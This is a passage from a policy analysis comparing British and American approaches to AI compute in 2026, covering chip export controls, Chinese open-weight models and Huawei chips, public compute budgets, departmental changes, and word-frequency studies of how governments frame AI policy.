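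Another, less obvious drawback is American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that companies were adopting these models because they were cheap, easy to adapt and good. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the chairs' examples. The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American alternatives.

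Chip controls cannot limit this kind of spread, because the American user supplies the compute. They may encourage it, since a developer with too few chips to serve foreign customers loses little by letting them run the model themselves. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) argues that scarcity probably also prompted many of the efficient methods that Chinese developers have published. But scarcity cannot be the only reason for releasing weights, because Meta released weights earlier and had plenty of chips.

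Airbnb faces a different danger from the sudden cut-off in June. A Chinese developer could decline to release the next version of its model, or a model could contain a hidden weakness that its users never find.

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through a website or app. It exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for open-source releases. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. The controls would give Beijing a lever much like the one Washington used in June, though it would be too simple to call them retaliation.

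That matters to a country like Britain, because the strongest open-weight models that the Leeds hospital could keep as a fallback are Chinese. Woodward and Rogoyski find this fallback more capable and more politically exposed than people commonly assume. American pressure or a Chinese licence refusal could stop the hospital from getting the next version.

The loss of allies' trust is the hardest drawback to measure, and the controls depend on that trust. Dutch and Japanese companies make much of the equipment that China cannot buy, and South Korean companies lead in HBM. A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would press the Netherlands and Japan to restrict equipment sales further. The United States is therefore asking for help from allies that it cut off without warning in June. If one of them refused, China could gain more from that ally's chipmaking machines than it has lost through several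 rounds of chip rules.

### Telling failure from delay

Chinese models would keep improving whether the controls had failed or had only slowed China's progress. Nobody can observe how China would have progressed without the controls, so the best substitute is to compare companies and stages of development that the controls affect differently.

Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on Nvidia chips overseas, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei. If the November rule bites, Moonshot and Alibaba should lose ground to the other two during 2027. (The late GLM-5.5 is already an awkward case, because it comes from one of the better-prepared developers.)

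American companies have also been cracking down on distillation, which could cause a slowdown that looks like an effect of chip controls. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two effects to appear at different times. Distillation mainly helps refine a model after its main training run, so losing it should soon delay intermediate updates, while losing rented compute should delay the next flagship models, which need large new training runs.

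The most informative test will be a leading model trained entirely on Chinese chips. The delivery company Meituan says it trained its LongCat model on more than 50,000 of them, and Tech Buzz China and Cunningham find this plausible, but LongCat performs well below the leading models. They estimate that 50,000 of Huawei's newest chips could complete a training run the size of K3's in about 49 days, while the same number of Nvidia's GB300s would take about five. The final run may use a fifth or less of the computing a new model requires, so the slower chips would also delay months of experiments.

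DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei chips. An earlier attempt to train another model, R2, on them failed even after Huawei sent engineers to help.

| What to watch in 2027 | If the controls are slowing China | If they are failing |
|---|---|---|
| Lag on the British cyber tests | Grows beyond 4–7 months | Stays the same or shrinks |
| Developers that relied on renting abroad | Fall behind those that use Huawei chips | Keep pace with them |
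| DeepSeek V5 and other models trained on Chinese chips | Arrive late or well below American models of the same date | Match American models on a normal schedule |
| Limits on the use of Chinese AI services | Continue despite higher spending | End without more foreign chips |
| Huawei's output | Stays at a few per cent of Nvidia's or less | Rises far above Epoch AI's forecasts |

These signs will mean little without a check on enforcement. If the lag stays at six months while Chinese developers rent a million H100-equivalents through shell companies, BIS will have failed to enforce its rule, and the effect of a real shortage will still be unknown.

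Evidence that restrictions delay rivals would not show that they make anyone safer. The AI Security Institute treats the 4 to 7 months before open-weight models catch up as time for defenders to prepare, so a better measure would be how many serious flaws defenders repaired in that time. The June order hindered some of those defenders by cutting them off from Mythos 5.

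## How the two countries compare, and what explains the difference

The American government can withhold chips and models from other countries, and the British government mostly has to plan for that possibility. The two governments also organise and fund their policies differently. The table compares them as of early December 2026.

| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Lead departments | Cabinet Office for AI strategy, business department for industry and investment screening, Treasury for the Data Centre Covenant | Commerce for chip exports, Energy for federal sites, Pentagon for military computing, director of national intelligence for coordination |
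| Main legal powers | Planning and grid law, investment screening, short-term emergency regulations | Export controls, emergency economic powers, Defense Production Act |
| Public money | Up to £2 billion for public compute by 2030, and up to £560 million for the Sovereign AI fund | Nearly $30 billion requested for military AI infrastructure in 2027, and $9 billion for the intelligence agencies |
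| Private capacity | About 1.8 gigawatts of data centres in 2025, many poorly suited to AI | Most of the world's AI compute, which draws tens of gigawatts |
| Main beneficiaries | Researchers, start-ups and safety testers | Military and intelligence agencies, large developers and cloud companies |
| Measure of success | Services keep running, though official targets only measure size | A lead over China, with no stated margin |
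| Treatment of allies | Shares research machines with them, and asks Washington for access to models | Sells them chips and models, and can cut them off |
| Emergency arrangements | Plans to redirect the AIRR and hold exercises with data centres | Priority orders, a pilot reserve office and proposed priority access for the military |

Public spending in the two countries is hard to compare. Britain has committed £2 billion over about five years, mostly for research, while the American sums are requests that Congress may cut and would pay for military and intelligence computing. As a rough comparison, Britain plans to spend about $540 million a year. The Pentagon has asked for more than 50 times as much, though the American economy is only about eight times the size of Britain's.

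The two countries also treat allies differently. The UK government belongs to EuroHPC, Europe's supercomputing partnership, which gives British researchers access to some of the world's largest machines. It has also begun collaborating with Canada and France. Kendall wanted to go further and invest jointly with other "middle powers" in parts of the AI industry where they share an advantage. The US government offers its technology to any country willing to join "America's AI alliance", so most allies take part as customers.

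### Five megawatts and 946

Isambard-AI, the largest machine in the AIRR, draws about 5 megawatts. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the largest AI data centre in the United States, Colossus 2, had 946 megawatts of computing equipment. That is about 190 times Isambard-AI's power draw.

Isambard-AI is a public research machine and Colossus 2 is privately owned, so their ratio is not a measure of how the two governments' efforts compare. Each national centre the Pentagon plans would have over 100 megawatts, at least 20 times as much as Isambard-AI. Among private companies, Nebius has promised to raise its British capacity to 65 megawatts, about one-fifteenth of Colossus 2's.

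The gap should narrow if Britain meets its 2030 target for the AIRR, which is equivalent to about 105,000 H100s. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs draws 130 to 180 megawatts, so the whole AIRR would draw about 140 to 190 megawatts, or less with newer chips. That is at most a fifth of the power Colossus 2 already has, and American companies will keep building.

### What each explanation would lead one to expect

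The two countries differ in what they make, how much they can spend and which departments are in charge. Any of these could help explain why their policies differ, as could the more obvious possibility that British officials think about resilience and American officials think about security. Each explanation would leave different evidence.

- If framing drives policy, governments should change their instruments when they change their language.
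- If position in the supply chain matters most, producers should sometimes withhold what they make and buyers should spread their risks, whatever either side calls its policy.
- If money matters most, a rich buyer should be able to behave like a producer.
- If institutions matter most, policy should change when compute moves to another department.

A comparison of two countries can't separate four causes that would mostly produce the same differences. Cases where only one cause changed help separate them, as do comparisons with a few other countries.

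### Similar instruments, different reasons

Britain's AIRR and America's NAIRR both offer researchers computing time they could not otherwise afford, but the two governments justify them differently. British ministers cite sovereignty and resilience among their reasons, while American officials present NAIRR as a way to produce open models with American values. Both governments also want secure places where researchers can work on sensitive public data, at National Supercomputing Centres in Britain and at the National Science Foundation and the Energy Department in the United States.

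The main difference is that Britain buys most of the AIRR's machines, while the United States mostly borrows NAIRR's. Neither the resilience framing nor the security framing requires this. If anything, a government focused on security might prefer to own its computers. A more likely reason is that American officials can ask for help from domestic companies that hold most of the world's AI compute, whereas British officials would have to ask those same American companies.

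Both countries have also adopted faster planning for data centres, though for different stated reasons. British ministers speak of growth and resilience, while Trump speaks of a race with China. But developers in both countries complain that they wait years for permission and power.

Both governments decided to help developers build, but their different ideas of the danger seem to have influenced what they ask for in return. Britain asks for local benefits and secure access for critical services through its Data Centre Covenant, while the Trump administration mainly wants to keep foreign adversaries' technology out.

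Even some of the conditions have more to do with the supply chain. The US government wants American data centres to use American products. The UK government's roadmap similarly describes its ideal as an AI Growth Zone that runs on "a full UK-designed compute stack", from chips to software. US officials can make domestic products a requirement because American companies design most AI chips. If the UK did the same today, very few data centres could open.

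### When the language changed

Between 2023 and 2026, British officials described compute first in terms of science, then sovereignty, and then hard power. Public supercomputers remained central to policy throughout. The largest interruption came in 2024, when the government cancelled the Edinburgh machine for financial reasons.

The new language may have had more influence on newer measures. The Sovereign AI fund, the promise to buy inference chips and the £400 million that the Ministry of Defence has ringfenced for British innovation all favour domestic companies. Scientific need alone would not have justified this, since scientists can do good work on foreign chips. But ministers also like to support domestic companies for the sake of jobs, so they might have done this without the new language.

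The American record is similar. Trump dropped most of Biden's language about human rights and global norms, but he kept the controls on the most advanced chips, and in November 2026 his officials returned to part of the Diffusion Rule's approach.

None of the four explanations accounts for Trump's decision in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell H200s to China. American officials were still calling for dominance over China, the same bureau ran the controls, and neither American wealth nor the supply chain had changed much. Trump's wish for good relations with Beijing is probably a better explanation.

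### What governments do when they have something to withhold

Woodward and Rogoyski count only the United States and China as producer states, and say that the two control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI. Britain is not a producer even though it hosts Google DeepMind, one of the leading developers, because DeepMind's parent company is American and the American government has authority over it.

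Britain uses security powers where it has something to protect. Ministers made Nexperia give up Newport Wafer Fab well before Kendall began to speak of hard power. They used investment screening much as American officials use export licences, to keep technology from a particular country. A government concerned only with resilience would have had little reason to object to an owner who kept the factory running.

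China's proposed export controls on AI are further evidence for the supply-chain explanation. Chinese officials describe AI policy very differently than American officials do, but they began preparing similar controls once Chinese companies had models that foreigners wanted.

The United Arab Emirates shows that wealth alone does not give a country control over the supply of AI chips. It has more than enough money to pay for a 5-gigawatt campus and can supply the energy, but it still needs American permission to import the chips. Its wealth has made it a very large customer, but it cannot deny compute to anyone who buys directly from Nvidia.

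A country that has something to withhold does not necessarily want to withhold it. The Dutch government, for example, restricted ASML's sales to China because of American pressure. Dependent states also respond differently from one another. *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*, in The Straits Times, reports that officials in France and Germany want Europe to rely as little as possible on models and software from Silicon Valley. Kendall never asked for that much. Britain, France and Germany have broadly similar positions in the supply chain, so something else must explain the difference, and political beliefs about the United States are a plausible explanation.

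### How much would more money change?

Chatham House argues that Britain cannot and should not try to out-build the United States or China, because money is limited, energy is expensive and data centres are unpopular. It proposes that Britain aim for enough domestic capacity for critical inference and offer any surplus to start-ups and universities.

In ITPro's *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*, executives from firms including BT, PA Consulting and the AI lab Cosine ask the government for at least £20 billion over five years in public investment, purchase guarantees and co-investment, some of which would go to their own firms. That is ten times the current budget for public compute. But at about $27 billion, it is less than a tenth of the more than $300 billion that, according to the UK government, hyperscalers committed to computing infrastructure in 2025 alone.

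An extra £20 billion would buy Britain a good deal of protection. If the government spent all of it on chips and data centres at the Institute for Progress's price of $45,000 per H100, it could have about 600,000 H100s, nearly six times the AIRR's target for 2030. The real number would be lower, because the executives would also spend the money on power, networks and models. But Britain would still buy the chips from Nvidia or another foreign company, under American export rules, so it would gain nothing it could deny to other countries.

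Safety testing is an exception to the usual pattern. The American government's centre for testing models receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The United States could easily afford more. One reason for the gap may be that Trump dismisses the need for international guardrails, while Burnham wants them. Another is that testing gives Britain early access to American models, which it has few other ways to get.

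### Does it matter which department is in charge?

Until July 2026, the difference seemed simple to explain by which departments were in charge of compute. Britain had put a science ministry in charge and got research computers. In the United States, where the Commerce Department and the Pentagon were responsible, the results were export controls and classified data centres. BCS's *All change in government departments for the tech sector* describes the science ministry's original remit as economic growth and making Britain a science and technology superpower, which fits the policies it produced.

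Burnham then abolished the ministry. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, AI strategy and the AI Security Institute went to the Cabinet Office, and science went to an enlarged business department. The unit that screens investments for national security moved from the Cabinet Office to the business department. Cyber policy went to the department for culture, media and sport. The Record reported that this separated cyber policy from AI security work for the first time. If Burnham had seen AI mainly as a security problem, he would probably have kept the two together.

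In Britain, one possible cause changed within days while the country's place in the supply chain stayed the same. Four months later, the AIRR, the Sovereign AI fund and the 6-gigawatt target remain. The Treasury has published the Data Centre Covenant, but it mostly extends the help with power and planning that Starmer's ministers had offered.

That is evidence against institutions having a strong effect, but four months is a short time to replace a policy, and officials may have been busy with the move. Raconteur reports industry estimates that the reorganisation could take six months, and notes that the Sovereign AI fund now answers to two departments. If the new departments want a different policy, the change would first show in the next round of spending decisions.

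Evidence from inside the American government better supports institutions as an explanation. The National Science Foundation runs NAIRR, the American instrument most like Britain's. The Treasury and the Commerce Department disagreed about the November rule on renting chips abroad, although both worked for the same president and accepted the same broad aim. If Commerce had kept control of the draft, the rule would probably have been looser or come later.

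Leaders also choose institutions to suit their view of the problem. Burnham and Trump both brought AI policy closer to the centre of government in 2026. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* announced a taskforce on growth and public services under Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser best known for the Vaccines Taskforce. Less than three months later, Trump created his Super Intelligence Force and put the director of national intelligence in charge. Framing and institutions are hard to treat as rival causes here, because the framing seems to have influenced who was chosen to lead.

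The largest difference between the two countries is that the United States denies compute to others and Britain does not. Of the four factors, position in the supply chain best explains this difference. How each government frames compute explains less of it than their speeches suggest, but better explains who benefits from public help and what the government asks for in return.

### What studies of official wording can show

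Researchers have tried to measure framing more systematically by counting words. In their study of European, American and Chinese texts from 2023 to 2025, Guo and Zhang recorded which terms appeared within 15 words of each other, and gave each pair a score called normalised pointwise mutual information:

score = ln[p(x,y) ÷ (p(x) × p(y))] ÷ −ln p(x,y)

Here p(x) is the share of 15-word windows that contain the term x, and p(x,y) is the share that contain both x and y. The score is 0 if the two terms appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 if they always appear together.

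Suppose that, out of 1,000 windows, "safety" appears in 100, "robustness" in 20, and both in 10. By chance, both would be expected in two windows, so they appear together five times as often as expected. The score is ln 5 ÷ −ln 0.01, or about 0.35. In the American texts, this pair scored 0.383. In the European texts, "safety" scored 0.517 with "health", and in the Chinese texts, the equivalent word scored 0.242 with "stability".

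Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same words for different things because each turns threats into rules through its existing legal and administrative habits. That is close to the institutional explanation, but the choice of texts may explain some of the pattern. The European Union's AI Act is partly a product-safety law, and "health and safety" is a stock phrase in such laws. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a difference in vocabulary could look like a difference in policy.

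The study's word counts are also a poor guide to compute policy. The most connected American terms include "risk", "privacy" and "automated system", which reflect the concerns of Biden's 2023 order. Chips and export controls are not among the leading terms, although the United States was tightening its chip controls, the most forceful part of its AI policy, during those years.

Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) use a different method in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*. They score AI policy proposals, mainly American ones, on how strongly each emphasises five aims: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, competition, and industrial policy. They built the scoring rules from experts' judgements and computer analysis of the texts. They also compared their scores with those of commercial language models, whose answers can vary with the prompt and the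 model.

Carvão and colleagues' categories suit this question because they place "economic resilience" under industrial policy, which is scored separately from national security, so a proposal can score highly on both. But the scores measure emphasis, not whether a policy works, so a plan could score highly on resilience without funding any backup generators.

Neither study compares British and American policy on compute. Carvão and colleagues say their method can be used in any jurisdiction, so researchers could score the British and American plans year by year and check whether new policy instruments followed a change of emphasis. Even if they did, a change in the supply chain could have caused both the new emphasis and the new instruments. For example, the order against Fable and Mythos gave British ministers, in the same week, a new argument and a practical reason to buy alternatives.

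### Are the two countries converging?

British ministers use more security language than they did. Kendall called AI the engine of "hard power" before a business audience at Bloomberg in January 2026, and repeated the phrase at RUSI, a defence think tank, in April. She used it again with the technology industry in June, in *Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week*, where she cited the concentrated ownership of compute as a reason for greater sovereign control. The range of audiences shows that she was not using the phrase just to please defence experts.

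Spending has moved in the same direction. ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) describes a package of more than £600 million for AI. It includes £165 million for protection against biological threats, £120 million for the AI Security Institute, £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure and £60 million for a national cyber defence network. These four items make up roughly two-thirds of the package. Another £60 million goes to the Sovereign AI fund, and LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI* reports a further £60 million for contracts to use AI in the NHS and elsewhere. None of these items is mainly for buying compute.

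The British government is paying to protect people from hackers, new diseases and unsafe models. None of the money is meant to keep compute from a rival, which is an aim of American security policy. Britain also still depends on American companies. LBC reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will put up to £200 million into a new biosecurity laboratory, twice the government's contribution.

The two governments have moved further apart on the control of AI itself. Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, according to 10 Downing Street, and wants the G20 to agree on human control. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, the Associated Press reported.

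American officials have taken up ideas familiar to British emergency planners. The proposals for a computing reserve would decide in advance who gets machines in a crisis, and Trump has told the armed forces not to depend on single vendors. The British executives who asked for £20 billion want almost the same rule. ITPro quotes Cosine as saying that no critical public service should depend on "a single model, provider, or cloud stack".

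Trump's version of the rule protects national security agencies, while the British version would also protect hospitals and power companies. The American reserve began as a civilian idea, but most newer proposals and nearly all the money are for the military.

For the two approaches to converge more fully, Britain would have to try to keep compute from a rival, or the United States would have to guarantee it to civilian services. The ban on risky suppliers that British ministers considered in August is a small step towards the American approach. The two governments may come closest in the AI and autonomy partnership that Burnham announced in September, which TechRadar says is meant to protect infrastructure ranging from sea lanes to airspace. British and American officials would defend some of the same systems, although most of the models and chips would probably come from the United States.
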